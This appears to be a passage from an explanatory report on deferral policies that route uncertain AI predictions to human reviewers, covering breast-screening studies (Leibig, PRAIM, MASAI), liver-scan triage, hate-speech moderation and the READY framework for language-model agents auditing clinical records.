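Two studies of similar systems in German breast screening show how much the results depend on what the system is compared with. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated a system that clears mammograms it confidently classifies as normal, marks those it confidently classifies as suspicious, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. The simulation used radiologists' original decisions and assumed that they would accept every confident prediction.

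| At two sites not used in training | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Combined system | about 89.8% | about 94.4% |

The combined system was better than the AI alone mainly because radiologists decided the uncertain mammograms. Those decisions can't explain its advantage over radiologists alone, because they were the same in both calculations. Clearing a mammogram automatically can prevent a false alarm but can't find a cancer that the radiologist missed, so the whole gain of 2.6 points in sensitivity must have come from the "safety net", the AI's confident warnings that a mammogram is suspicious.

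Leibig and colleagues compared the system with one radiologist, although two radiologists read each mammogram in the German programme. They also counted only cancers that screening found, so the results don't show how the system would do on cancers that both radiologists missed. Vara, the company that makes the system, funded the study.

The later PRAIM study tested Vara's system in actual screening. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from more than 460,000 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. In the AI group, at least one used software that tagged clearly normal mammograms and warned the radiologist if they had judged a highly suspicious one to be normal. The software gave no prediction when its confidence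 was low, so the study's design is close to the advice design.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI system and 5.7 without it. They called back 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with the system and 38.3 without it, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

Most of the gain in detection probably came from the safety net. Radiologists saw 2,233 of its warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 women being called back and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with a total gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

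A safety net is almost the reverse of abstention, since it shows a confident prediction to someone who has already reached the opposite conclusion. PRAIM is good evidence for using predictions this way. It can't show whether hiding the uncertain predictions helped, because its comparison group had no AI support. Testing that would have required some radiologists to see the uncertain predictions too.

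The study didn't assign mammograms at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each one, and some used it for those tagged normal and switched to other software for the rest. This left more suspicious mammograms in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to adjust for which radiologists read the mammogram and whether the AI had tagged it normal. Before adjustment, the difference in detection was only about 0.5 per 1,000. Further checks gave results similar to the adjusted one, but a randomised trial wouldn't have depended so heavily on the adjustment.

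A system can find more cancers without making fewer errors. About 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that hasn't spread into surrounding tissue and might never have caused harm. Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up to see whether the system reduces the number of cancers that appear between screenings.

Sweden's MASAI trial randomised women to AI-supported screening or the standard programme. The AI system used the risk of cancer to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram, and it also supported those radiologists as they read. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of mammograms went to a single radiologist, and the reading workload fell by 44.3%. AI-supported screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the standard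 programme, with the same rate of false positives. The gain therefore came from both AI advice and a different division of labour, and the trial didn't test withholding uncertain predictions.

A threshold that worked on past cases may also need changing once the system is in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms, then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without letting it affect care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the threshold had to change. A silent run like this is a sensible first stage for any deferral policy because, before anyone depends on the system, it records the predictions and shows how many cases staff would receive.

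### CoDoC and liver scans

CoDoC, introduced in 2023, uses an AI tool's confidence scores to combine the strengths of the tool and radiologists, according to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*. The benefit of deferral in such a system is the improvement over the AI tool alone, while an improvement over radiologists may come from the cases that are not deferred.

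The same paper tested a related system for judging the severity of liver scarring from CT scans. The system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most severe stage, and the model was better at recognising early scarring. The system could use these differences, as well as the model's uncertainty, to choose which scans to send to radiologists, much as learning to defer does. The reduction in radiologists' work doesn't measure how accurately they would judge the remaining scans after being told that the model had deferred.

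### Content moderation and language-model agents

Some of the strongest results outside medicine come from Palomba and colleagues' test on hate speech. When the model deferred about a tenth of posts to people, they were 29.5 percentage points more accurate than the model on those posts, which raises accuracy over all posts by about 3 points. Deferring every post would have raised it by only 1.9 points, so past some point, deferring more posts lowered accuracy here too.

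Deferral didn't help on every task. With galaxy images, people were less accurate than the model on the deferred cases when coverage was below 70%, and their advantage at 80% and 90% coverage wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Palomba and colleagues showed results for the most accurate of seven deferral systems on each dataset. Most of the seven also take human accuracy into account, so these results are weaker evidence for deferring based on model uncertainty alone. The study used existing datasets and didn't test how deferral affects people's behaviour.

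Muric and Minton propose their two-threshold method for uses such as fraud detection and content moderation. They tested it by simulating 10,000 cases at a time under 900 combinations of thresholds. Because their simulated reviewers never make mistakes, the simulations can show where more review brings little benefit, but not where it starts to add errors, as it did with the ultrasound scans and hate speech.

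Chatrath and colleagues include human review when they test a deferral policy for language-model agents. Their framework, READY, adds the agent's successes on the clinical audits it completes alone to the reviewers' successes on the audits it passes on. It then tests whether the total meets a reliability target on new cases. The researchers designed the method for other kinds of office work too.

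These tests assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, so no policy could have been shown to exceed 90% reliability. To make the assumption easier to check, READY calculates the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each policy would still meet its target. For a target of 76%, GPT-5.5's policy needed reviewers to be right on at least 66% of the audits they received, while MiniMax-M3's needed 85%. An organisation could measure its reviewers' actual accuracy with a fairly small sample. If they are right about 80% of the time, roughly 250 escalated audits with independently checked answers would measure their accuracy to within 5 percentage points.

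Better reviewers can't make every policy pass. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of audits to people and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target, but it failed because the cautious lower estimate was 72.5%, below the target. It would have failed even with perfect reviewers, because nearly all of the uncertainty came from the 89% of audits that the agent completed alone.

A deferral policy can also meet its reliability target without reducing errors. If reviewers are right on 70% of the audits they receive, GPT-5.5's policy passes the test, but review adds errors if the agent would have been right on 75% of the same audits. An organisation should therefore compare the reviewers' accuracy on those audits with that of the agent's own answers, which READY already records.

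Those recorded answers are enough to compare thresholds only if the agent finishes its work before anyone decides whether to review it. Many agents, however, can ask for help partway through a task. If a reviewer corrects an agent's first search, everything the agent does afterwards may change. Chatrath and colleagues therefore say the organisation must run or simulate the task again under each policy it wants to compare. They also require a new test after any material change to the agent, its tools or the kinds of case it receives.
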